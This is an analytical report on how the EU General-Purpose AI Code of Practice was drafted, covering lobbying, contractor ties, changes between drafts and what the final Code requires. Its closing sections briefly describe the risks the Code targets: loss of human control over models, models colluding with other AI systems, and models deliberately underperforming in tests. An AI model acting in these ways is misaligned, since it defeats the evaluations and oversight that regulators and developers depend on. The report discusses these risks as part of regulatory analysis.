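| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Working groups from 13 January; providers from 20 January; plenary 27 January |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Working groups from 17 March; providers from 24 March; plenary 28 March |
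| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | No public schedule |

Most of the 2025 dates come from the timetable on the European Commission's web page about the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In January, providers met the chairs the week after everyone's written comments were due. This order favoured the providers, because they could respond to points raised in the working groups, and nobody outside those meetings had a scheduled chance to reply to the providers before the next draft. In March, the written deadline fell after the provider workshops, which was fairer, at least in principle.

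Fewer people responded as the process went on. The general feedback form received about 229 responses for the second draft and about 158 for the third. Responses to a separate form for Working Group 2 fell from about 150 to 107. Some participants may have stopped responding because they were satisfied, but fatigue is at least as likely an explanation, since many organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

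National governments met the chairs separately, through a subgroup of the AI Board. One meeting took place in January, and the Commission planned another for March. Public bodies from other countries attended the plenary as observers.

### Two kinds of access

Most of what outsiders know about the meetings comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory published with LobbyControl at the end of April 2025. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying. They relied on interviews with participants, some of them anonymous, and on lobby papers they had obtained. Those quoted on how the meetings were run come mainly from civil society and authors' groups, and the Commission did not reply before publication. The account is therefore one-sided, but official documents confirm its central claim that providers had meetings with the chairs that others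 could not attend.

Fifteen of the organisations invited to these workshops, nearly half the total, were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some European developers, such as Mistral AI, were also invited. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) describes how the chairs led the discussion and asked guiding questions, some of them based on the providers' consultation responses. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

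Everyone else met the chairs in working groups of about 300 people. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. There was no chat, and participants could not unmute themselves. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said participants could react to other speakers only with emojis. The article in MediaLaws similarly describes ten preselected speakers per meeting, online polls and a questionnaire. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that the deadline to apply for a speaking slot sometimes passed before the document under discussion was available.

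Participants also found it hard to organise among themselves. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but never got one. Hoping to find allies, she wrote down the names that appeared on her screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards. The AI Office had said only that it might publish the names.

The Commission may have broken its promise to make minutes of the provider workshops available to all plenary participants. It made the promise in the call and repeated it before the first workshop, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the minutes. The Commission's files do contain minutes of about five workshops, though it is not clear whether these were the provider workshops. If the sources are right, this failure matters more than the awkward software, because the minutes would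 have let a writers' association, for instance, see what companies had told the chairs about copyright and reply to it.

Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop and got one after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. MediaLaws, by contrast, says that only providers were ever invited to a separate workshop. Van der Geest's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and comes from someone who was closely involved.

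Some complaints in the investigation are weaker than others. For example, the investigation says the AI Office did not announce the delay to the third draft, which simply arrived in participants' inboxes. But before the draft came out, Kutterer and Karathanasis had already cited a new Commission timeline that postponed it by at least a month.

In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. By headcount Google was right, because a little over thirty organisations were on the list for the provider workshops and about 350 others took part in the wider process. Some in industry also counted the chairs among the other stakeholders. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

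The numbers mattered less than Google suggested, because the plenary never voted and 350 organisations could not outvote thirty. Nor were the 350 a bloc, since they included European corporations and small businesses as well as human rights groups. Influence depended on persuading the chairs, and a provider with a seat in a small meeting had a much better chance of doing that than a campaigner responding with an emoji. Microsoft and Google also worked outside the formal process, sending confidential papers on the Code to national governments, whose representatives had their own meetings with the chairs.

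The Commission said it held separate workshops for providers because they are the Code's main addressees under Article 56. The workshops also have a practical justification, since a chair who wants to require a certain kind of safety test has to know whether it can be done and what it would cost, and often only the developers can say. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, called the arrangement a possible compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return.

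That is a good argument for holding the workshops, but not for keeping what happened in them from others. The Chatham House rule allows participants to pass on what was said. The argument is also weaker for copyright, which the first workshop covered along with systemic risk. Authors and publishers, on the other side of the copyright dispute, have knowledge that the chairs needed just as much.

After the investigation appeared, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had been equally able to take part, "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His statement is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which offered providers the workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". The Commission could have defended the unequal access on its merits, which would have been more convincing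 than denying it.

### The contractors

Under an existing framework contract from 2022, the AI Office also hired three organisations to support the drafting: Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian consultancy; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

According to the call, contractors might take on logistical and administrative tasks, including "consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three contractors managed relations with participants, handled external communications and collected questions for meetings. They also reviewed or summarised the written comments. Wavestone would not say which tasks it had performed, and the other two did not respond.

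The timetable gave the job of summarising comments some importance. The chairs had three weeks to deal with 354 responses, so they can hardly have studied every one closely, and whoever prepares a summary decides which points stand out. The concern is that the contractors had business relations with companies whose comments they were handling, though there is no evidence that they slanted their summaries.

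The ties differ in kind:

- In 2023 Microsoft chose Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and in late 2024, with the drafting under way, Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award. It also had partnerships with the cloud businesses of Google and Amazon.
- Accenture bought Intellera in April 2024. It describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
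- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

An earlier press report said that none of Wavestone's clients were providers of general-purpose models. That may be literally true, since Microsoft was a partner in the Copilot work and the French companies were the customers, but a firm that earns money by installing Microsoft's AI still has an interest in how the EU regulates it. The CEPS fees look less serious, because five members at the top rate would bring in €150,000 a year in total, and think tanks commonly have corporate members.

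On 4 June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman. The Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The two groups argued that the Commission should have rejected bidders with a vested commercial interest. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* notes that the tender ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the performance of the contract, and that the Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case against giving policy-related contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

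The legal case is not clear-cut. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has co-written a report on conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the two groups that the Commission has wide discretion and that ties are not automatically a conflict. Demmke still thought the arrangement might be a political problem, and wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. The Commission could have resolved much of the uncertainty by publishing the declarations.

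No decision on the complaint appears to be public. In spring 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho listed three ongoing inquiries into AI (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). None concerned the contractors, and the only one about the Code was the separate case on energy reporting.

### The closed final round

The last stage of the drafting was the longest and the least visible, because the plenary had no further draft to comment on after 30 March 2025. Counting from the end of written comments, the chairs took three weeks to produce the second draft, about eight weeks to produce the third, and more than fourteen weeks to produce the final text.

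The Act required a code by 2 May. Four days before the deadline, the Commission would not say whether it would meet it, though one of its own consultation papers already pointed to May or June. The AI Office then told participants by email to expect the text "ahead of August 2025". MediaLaws attributes the delay to the volume of criticism of the third draft. The Commission also faced outside pressure from the US government's mission to the EU, which had sent it a letter against the Code, and from companies. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that companies were lobbying for a delay to the Act itself, which the Commission refused.

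Some companies apparently saw the text during these months. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that a few leading US firms had been given bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Their opinion article gives no source for this, but Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year and may well have known people involved. MediaLaws also mentions consultations with providers after the third draft. It is reasonably safe to conclude that providers had a say in the last round and the plenary did not. The public record does not show which companies read which version or what they asked for.

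This access was more valuable because it came in the last round. The Commission wanted the large developers to sign, and they could refuse. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to concede enough to get them. In earlier rounds, other participants could see a concession in the next draft and object to it, but in the last round there was no next draft for them to review.

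Civil society groups disagreed about how to respond. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them, though one representative worried that staying helped to "rubber stamp" it.

Some MEPs knew what was in the final version before the public did. On 9 July, a cross-party group sent the Commission written questions about the "last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). The Commission published the Code on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Benifei, whose letter a year earlier had called for an open process, was more positive about the finished Code. He and fellow MEP Michael McNamara acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had put the drafting under considerable pressure, but thought that it had still balanced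 the concerns of industry and civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

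## How the text changed between drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that unequal access to the chairs changed what they wrote, and that large technology companies had lobbied successfully for a much weaker Code. Readers can check part of this claim, because the Commission published all three drafts and some of the companies' lobby papers are public.

The most useful papers are in the German parliament's lobby register, under Microsoft's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) and Google's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Google sent a 102-page paper to the German economy ministry on 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft were due, and shorter papers to other recipients in February. Microsoft sent papers to the ministry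 on 10 February and 8 April, after the second and third drafts. The chairs may never have seen these papers, but the papers show what the companies wanted, and the companies presumably told the chairs much the same.

Industry and its critics fought hardest over three provisions:

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
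|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination as a systemic risk | On the list, as "large-scale illegal discrimination" | On the list, but without deliberate misuse | Off the list, among risks "for potential consideration" | Off the list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Copyright in third-party datasets | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before a contract | Assurances from the supplier, plausibility checks and random samples | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the supplier's web crawler | No separate measure |
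| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the model may add risk or the provider lacks expertise | Required, with less room for providers to exempt themselves | Required, with exceptions for similarly safe models and failed searches for an evaluator |

### The list of systemic risks

The Code lists risks that every provider that signs it has to assess, whether or not the provider considers them serious. In the first draft, which the European Commission published, the chairs listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Under that draft, signatories "may" identify others, such as major accidents or large-scale invasions of privacy. The chairs left open how to treat AI-generated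 child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wanted a broader entry on discrimination. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) objected to the word "large-scale" because companies might neglect discrimination against small minorities. It also objected to "illegal" because it is not yet fully clear how anti-discrimination law applies to these models.

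The chairs kept both words in their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and narrowed the entry further by excluding deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. They also merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", which left five risks. Below these, the draft listed "additional risks for consideration", including privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

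The first draft already had a weaker group of risks, which signatories were free to ignore, although Corporate Europe Observatory dates the split into two tiers to the second draft. The second draft was stricter in that it committed signatories to considering the additional risks. But its formal lower tier also meant that companies could ask the chairs to move a risk they disliked into it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft both asked for discrimination to be moved there, in identical wording.

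Google argued in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that the list should contain only risks that a provider can effectively mitigate in the model itself. Discrimination often depends on the application, for example when an employer uses AI to sort candidates, and the Act regulates such systems separately. The chairs had already made the counterargument in the second draft that a biased model can pass illegal discriminatory patterns on to many of the systems that other companies build on it.

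In the third draft, the chairs nevertheless moved discrimination off the main list. A provider now had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that the providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

Child protection and digital rights groups also protested. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, opposed downgrading fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures in an appendix. In April, 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that the draft departed from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which treats biased outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms. This was awkward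 for the chairs because one of them, Yoshua Bengio, had also chaired the report.

The legal dispute is about how to read the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A strict reading excludes discrimination, because old and weak models discriminate too. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading too narrow. The same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and Recital 110 of the Act names harmful bias and discrimination as examples.

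Both readings are defensible, but the chairs' wording in the second draft had made the strict one easier to defend. They had attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies, rather than its capabilities, but described manipulation as specific to high-impact capabilities.

This difference may explain why the chairs kept harmful manipulation on the main list after Microsoft asked them to move it off as well. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Microsoft argued that manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities, that it depends heavily on how a company deploys the model, and that the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. Manipulation is one of four risks named in the final Code, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

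The final text also made a concession to the critics. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four on the list. This is weaker protection than a place on the list, because each company still judges for itself whether such a risk is systemic.

### Copyright in other people's datasets

AI developers crawl the web for training data and also buy or download datasets that others have compiled. EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if the developer has lawful access to the works and their owners have not opted out. A company that acquires a dataset may not know whether the compiler met these conditions.

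The first draft required signatories to carry out due diligence before contracting with a dataset supplier and encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with opt-outs. The chairs made the measure much stricter in the second draft. A signatory had to seek assurances about a private dataset's copyright status, lawful access to its contents and compliance with the limits of the text and data mining exceptions, and then assess whether those assurances were plausible. If they were insufficient, particularly for public datasets, it had to study the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents, but it did not have to check every work. Larger companies also had to document their assessments.

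This change went against industry, but rightsholders were unhappy with the second draft too. Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' organisations, saw no sign that the chairs had considered rightsholders' interests. In *Intellectual property for all*, it also complained of "inexplicable special rights for AI providers" in the process. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the new checks on datasets, though rightsholders wanted much more. The European Writers' Council asked for a list of every copyrighted title used in training. Without one, authors cannot tell whether a company has respected their opt-outs, so they have little basis for a complaint.

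In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), Microsoft called for deleting both the dataset measure and a separate measure on lawful access, arguing that they would reverse the burden of proof by making providers prove their compliance in advance. Google complained of "substantial liability risk" and wanted the duty limited to reasonable efforts, although the chairs had already limited most of it to "reasonable and proportionate efforts". In a paper for the Swedish government, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

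The argument about the burden of proof seems overstated. The dataset measure required checks and records but did not change what an author has to prove in court. The companies may have had a more practical worry that such records could later help an author sue.

In the third draft, the chairs reduced the dataset measure to a single question, whether the supplier's crawler had obeyed robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated programs should leave alone. The copyright section of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) required signatories to make reasonable efforts to find this out, and checking the supplier's website could be enough. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a comparison by the law firm Slaughter and May, also describes the new measure as more limited.

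The chairs also narrowed the rule on lawful access to cover only web crawling. Crawlers could not bypass paywalls, and signatories had to make reasonable efforts to avoid sites that European courts or authorities had recognised as piracy sites. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the digital rights organisation Open Future, which pointed out that the draft did not cover downloading a ready-made archive of pirated books. Meta had used LibGen, an archive of 7.5 million pirated books, to train its Llama 3 model.

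In the draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard kept the ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model, with an exemption for open-source models. They weakened a neighbouring commitment, replacing "best efforts" to stop models from reproducing their training material with "reasonable efforts" to limit the risk. Corporate Europe Observatory incorrectly reported that the ban itself had become a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output.

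The introductory note to the copyright section says that the section keeps the core of the earlier drafts "in a simplified and clearer form", but does not explain why the dataset check became so much narrower. The German publishers' and booksellers' association, Börsenverein (2025), complained that the chairs had settled open legal questions to the disadvantage of authors. It also warned companies that they could follow the Code and still face private lawsuits.

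In the closed final round, the chairs dropped the dataset measure, as Microsoft had asked in February. Authors kept their legal rights, because copyright law still applies to bought and downloaded data, and Article 53 still requires developers to have a policy for complying with it. But authors lost a check that might have revealed violations and got nothing comparable in return.

Of the three provisions, this one looks most like regulatory capture. The evidence is not conclusive, because a buyer may be unable to trace how someone else collected billions of files. That is a reasonable argument for a lighter rule, but a less convincing one for having no specific rule.

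### Independent evaluation

The companies had a stronger legal argument on external testing but less success. The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office or suitable outside evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted at the time that the Act does not provide for such external audits. Recital 114 lets providers test their models internally or externally, as appropriate.

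The chairs explained that some participants had asked for stricter requirements for external assessment, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers said that there were too few qualified evaluators, that external assessments could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure might turn into a system of approval before release. As a compromise, the second draft required a provider to get an external assessment of a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A provider that found no qualified assessor after a good-faith search could rely on internal tests and explain why.

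The provider could also disagree with the assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. This addressed the fear of an approval system, because the provider did not need consent from the assessor or the AI Office before release.

Google still objected that mandatory third-party assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, engineering support and computing budgets, which it said went far beyond current practice.

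In the third draft, the chairs moved in the opposite direction. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found the safeguards "considerably diluted" overall since the first draft, with a narrower range of risks and apparently weaker whistleblower protection. But it welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from external assessment. Trade associations called these assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

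Microsoft tried again in April 2025, citing Recital 114. It proposed that the Code encourage external assessment rather than require it, and only if a model posed additional risks, its provider lacked expertise, and a qualified assessor was available. The second draft had required external assessment if either of the first two conditions was met. Large developers would rarely admit to lacking expertise, so Microsoft's version would have had little effect on them.

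The chairs kept the external evaluation requirement in the final Code despite three rounds of objections from industry. The requirement has exceptions for models that are similarly safe to earlier ones and for providers that search for a qualified evaluator and find none. These exceptions give providers considerable leeway.

### Performance indicators and publication

Industry did better on two matters that attracted less public attention. In the second draft, the chairs had attached performance indicators to many commitments. Google complained that these set "perverse incentives" and would distract from real safety. The chairs dropped all the indicators from the main text of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

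The loss of the indicators mattered less than it might seem, because many of them measured paperwork. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. A company could meet that target by setting the levels far too high. Other indicators were more substantive, such as whether a company gave independent researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a request.

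The first draft also committed signatories to publishing their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with redactions where necessary. Google called the second draft's transparency requirements excessive and a security risk. Under the final Code, companies publish only summaries, and only when needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. MEPs complained about this and other late removals just before the Code was published. The earlier drafts already allowed companies to redact details that could justifiably be kept secret because they would help an attacker.

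### Pressure from outside the plenary

The political climate changed while the chairs were working on the third draft. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI, and Commissioner Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". A week earlier, Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign the Code without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. Also in February, the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies.

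Soon after the third draft was published in March, a group of MEPs wrote to Virkkunen that the assessment and mitigation of risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports seven signatories, all of whom had led work on the AI Act for Parliament or for their political groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight current and former members. "Entirely voluntary" was a slight overstatement, since providers still had to examine foreseeable risks specific to high-impact capabilities. But the letter carried weight because its signatories had negotiated the law that the chairs were interpreting. The stronger wording on fundamental rights in the final Code may be partly due to them, though civil society groups were also asking for it.

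Lobby groups also remained concerned about the third draft, they told Kroet (2025) in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. In an open letter, twelve digital trade associations called it an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and said its reporting duties were too cumbersome, as Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports. From the other side, Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warned that US companies' influence could leave Europe with a meaningless document that legitimised those companies' existing practices. Both sides also had good tactical reasons to complain while the text was still open, so their complaints don't by themselves show that the draft was balanced.

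The US government's letter became public at the end of April. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the US Mission to the EU called the Code excessively burdensome and urged the Commission to pause implementation of the AI Act. The letter came too late to explain the changes in the third draft, although earlier US threats may have contributed to them. The letter may have influenced the final round of drafting, but the Commission did not grant the pause, and the chairs kept external evaluation in the Code.

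Some companies also kept asking for more time. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed improvements in the final Code but again called for a different timetable, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

### Did the drafts exceed the Act or fall short of it?

Industry argued that the chairs had gone beyond their mandate. Google wrote that the second draft revived ideas lawmakers had "debated and rejected", and called this "scope creep". On this view, if Parliament and the member states decide against a duty, 13 appointed experts should not bring it back through a code that companies feel pressure to sign. Industry could therefore see the later changes as bringing the text back in line with the Act. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) praised the final Code for being simpler than the first drafts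 and closer to the Act, though it still found the testing duties too vague.

The critics argued that the chairs' draft fell short of what the Act requires. If risks to fundamental rights can be systemic, a code that makes assessing them largely optional could let a company claim compliance while neglecting part of its duty under Article 55.

Microsoft cited Recital 114 against mandatory external testing, and CDT cited Recital 110 in favour of treating discrimination as a systemic risk. Recitals are not binding, and neither one settles the question it was cited on. Industry is right that the Act does not expressly require an outside evaluator, but a code that only repeated the Act would not explain how to comply. The critics have a good argument that discrimination can be a systemic risk, but their argument that every provider must treat it as one is weaker.

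### Why a matching change does not prove influence

Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to be removed from the list, and the chairs removed it, though not necessarily because the companies asked. The identical wording of the two papers is good evidence that the companies coordinated with each other, but it isn't evidence of how the chairs reacted.

The chairs may have decided that the Act's definition left them no choice. The second draft lists legal advice from the AI Office among the support they received. In a note in the same draft, the Office said that all providers needed a uniform definition of systemic risk and that the list might ultimately belong in its own guidelines. In their introduction to the final safety chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu (2025), the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but do not say which changes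 resulted from each.

Technical advice may also explain the changes. If independent researchers had also told the chairs that nobody could reliably measure discrimination in a model on its own, the companies' papers would have added little. The chairs may also have softened provisions simply to win signatures. That too would be industry influence, but it would come from companies' freedom to refuse rather than the quality of their arguments. The strategy is also risky, since Meta refused to sign anyway.

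Different records would help to tell these causes apart:

- The AI Office's legal advice, with dates, would show whether its lawyers had raised an objection before the companies did.
- The 336 responses to the second draft would show whether academics, evaluators or public bodies had asked for the same change.
- Minutes of the provider workshops would show which demands companies tied to their signatures.
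- The successive versions of the text from the closed final round, with a record of who saw each one, would show what changed after which meeting.

One chair, the copyright co-chair Professor Peukert, has published a record of meetings he held during the drafting. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* gives their dates, participants and subjects. Its early entries include a conference of Initiative Urheberrecht, so authors' groups had some contact with Peukert outside the plenary. The list shows who had a chance to persuade him, but not what they said or whether they persuaded him.

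Without the fuller records, the best available evidence of the chairs' reasons is what the companies won and lost. If the chairs had simply given in to lobbying, they would probably have removed manipulation from the risk list along with discrimination, and made external evaluation optional. Legal caution explains the change to the risk list fairly well, because the chairs removed the risk that least fitted the Act's definition. But it does not explain why they kept external evaluation, which the Act does not expressly require.

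It also does not explain the dataset measure, because the copyright duty in Article 53 makes no exception for data that somebody else collected. The wish to win signatures explains this change better. A nonprofit representative who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The chairs made their largest concessions where industry resistance was strongest. That pattern is suggestive, but it rests on one anonymous source and a comparison of three provisions.

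## What the final Code requires and what it leaves to developers

The final Code has twelve commitments in three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters have one commitment each and are meant for every provider. The Safety and Security chapter has the other ten and, as the European Commission notes, concerns only the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. That chapter details the steps a company must take and when it must report, but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

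### Transparency and copyright

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation duties in Article 53. A signatory keeps each model's documentation up to date, supplies the relevant parts to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model, and protects the records against errors and tampering. This mostly means filling in a Model Documentation Form, which has set fields for details such as the model's design, training data and computing use. Apart from the exemption for energy figures, the form leaves fairly little to a company's judgement.

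The copyright chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published at the same time, commits signatories to a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Their crawlers must respect paywalls and robots.txt opt-outs and avoid recognised piracy sites. Signatories must also take proportionate steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints from rightsholders. The chapter does not give authors the list of works that the European Writers' Council had asked for. They rely instead on the separate public summary of training content, which follows an AI Office template.

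### The framework

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the official text of the safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, which adds a statement by the chairs who wrote the chapter.

Suppose a signatory is training its first model above 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. It notifies the Commission on 1 February and plans to release the model on 3 May.

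The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and limit systemic risks. Its own decision-makers must approve, or "confirm", the framework within four weeks of the notification, so by 1 March, and at least two weeks before release. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, but it does not need the Office's approval.

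The framework has to include:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick extra tests;
- the criteria by which it will judge a risk acceptable, and the safeguards it will need as risk rises;
- an estimate of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now;
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to release;
- who in the company is responsible for what.

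The company must review the framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing. The review covers whether the framework is good enough and whether the company has followed it. Each update comes with a log of what changed and why. A company can relax its own criteria, but it has to explain the change to the AI Office.

The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the chapter's glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A company therefore cannot defend a weak method just by showing that its competitors use it too.

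### Identifying the risks

The company has no choice about four risks, which the Code treats as systemic for every model in its scope:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for malicious people to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
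- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling someone to distort, in a calculated way, what people believe or do. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the means are persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual.

For everything else, the company makes its own list, starting from five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material, damage to the environment and concentration of power. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

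The company then checks each candidate risk against the Act's definition of systemic risk and can remove any that it thinks don't meet the definition. On the strict reading of that definition, discrimination is excluded at this step. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the outcome a compromise and finds that the four named risks hardly refer to fundamental rights, except in the case of manipulation.

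The Code also lists possible sources of risk, such as a model's ability to learn new tasks or its tendency to collude with other AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues find that several of these closely match the problems of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. For each risk that stays on the list, the company writes scenarios for how the harm could happen.

### Testing, and when outsiders can be left out

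Next the company tests the model. It may choose among methods such as question sets, attempts to break the safeguards, and "uplift" studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without the model. Whichever it picks, it must try to bring out everything the model can do, working at least as hard at this as the people who might misuse the model. It must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming in tests.

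The company uses the results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. It can give these estimates in numbers or in words, and the Code's own examples range from a percentage with a sum in euros to "moderate". Two companies could therefore test the same ability and report results that nobody can compare.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI policy research group GovAI, finds that providers use different methods, points of comparison and reporting formats for biological risk, and that the rules leave them "considerable discretion". Companies have also paid less consistent attention to special cases, such as programmes that give trusted users a less restricted version of a model.

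For each risk, the company must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model or the company searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and explain itself to the AI Office.

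During the drafting, the think tank interface had recommended much the same rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after an unsuccessful search of four weeks, the same length as the Code's 20 business days. Under the Code, 20 business days is also enough testing time for most risks. Our company would have to start looking in early March, about eight weeks before release, to fit in both the search and the testing.

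The exception for similarly safe models goes further than interface proposed. The company itself decides whether the exception applies by comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". The new model must not raise any materially different danger scenarios, and it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. There must also be no known difference between the models that gives reason to expect more risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but any model released before the Code was published in July 2025 also qualifies if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

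A company that makes this finding for every risk doesn't need outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give them access afterwards. It also doesn't have to send the AI Office regular updates or publish a summary. But a company can't honestly use this exception for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors, and such models are the most worrying. The imagined model is the most powerful its developer has built, so the exception doesn't cover it.

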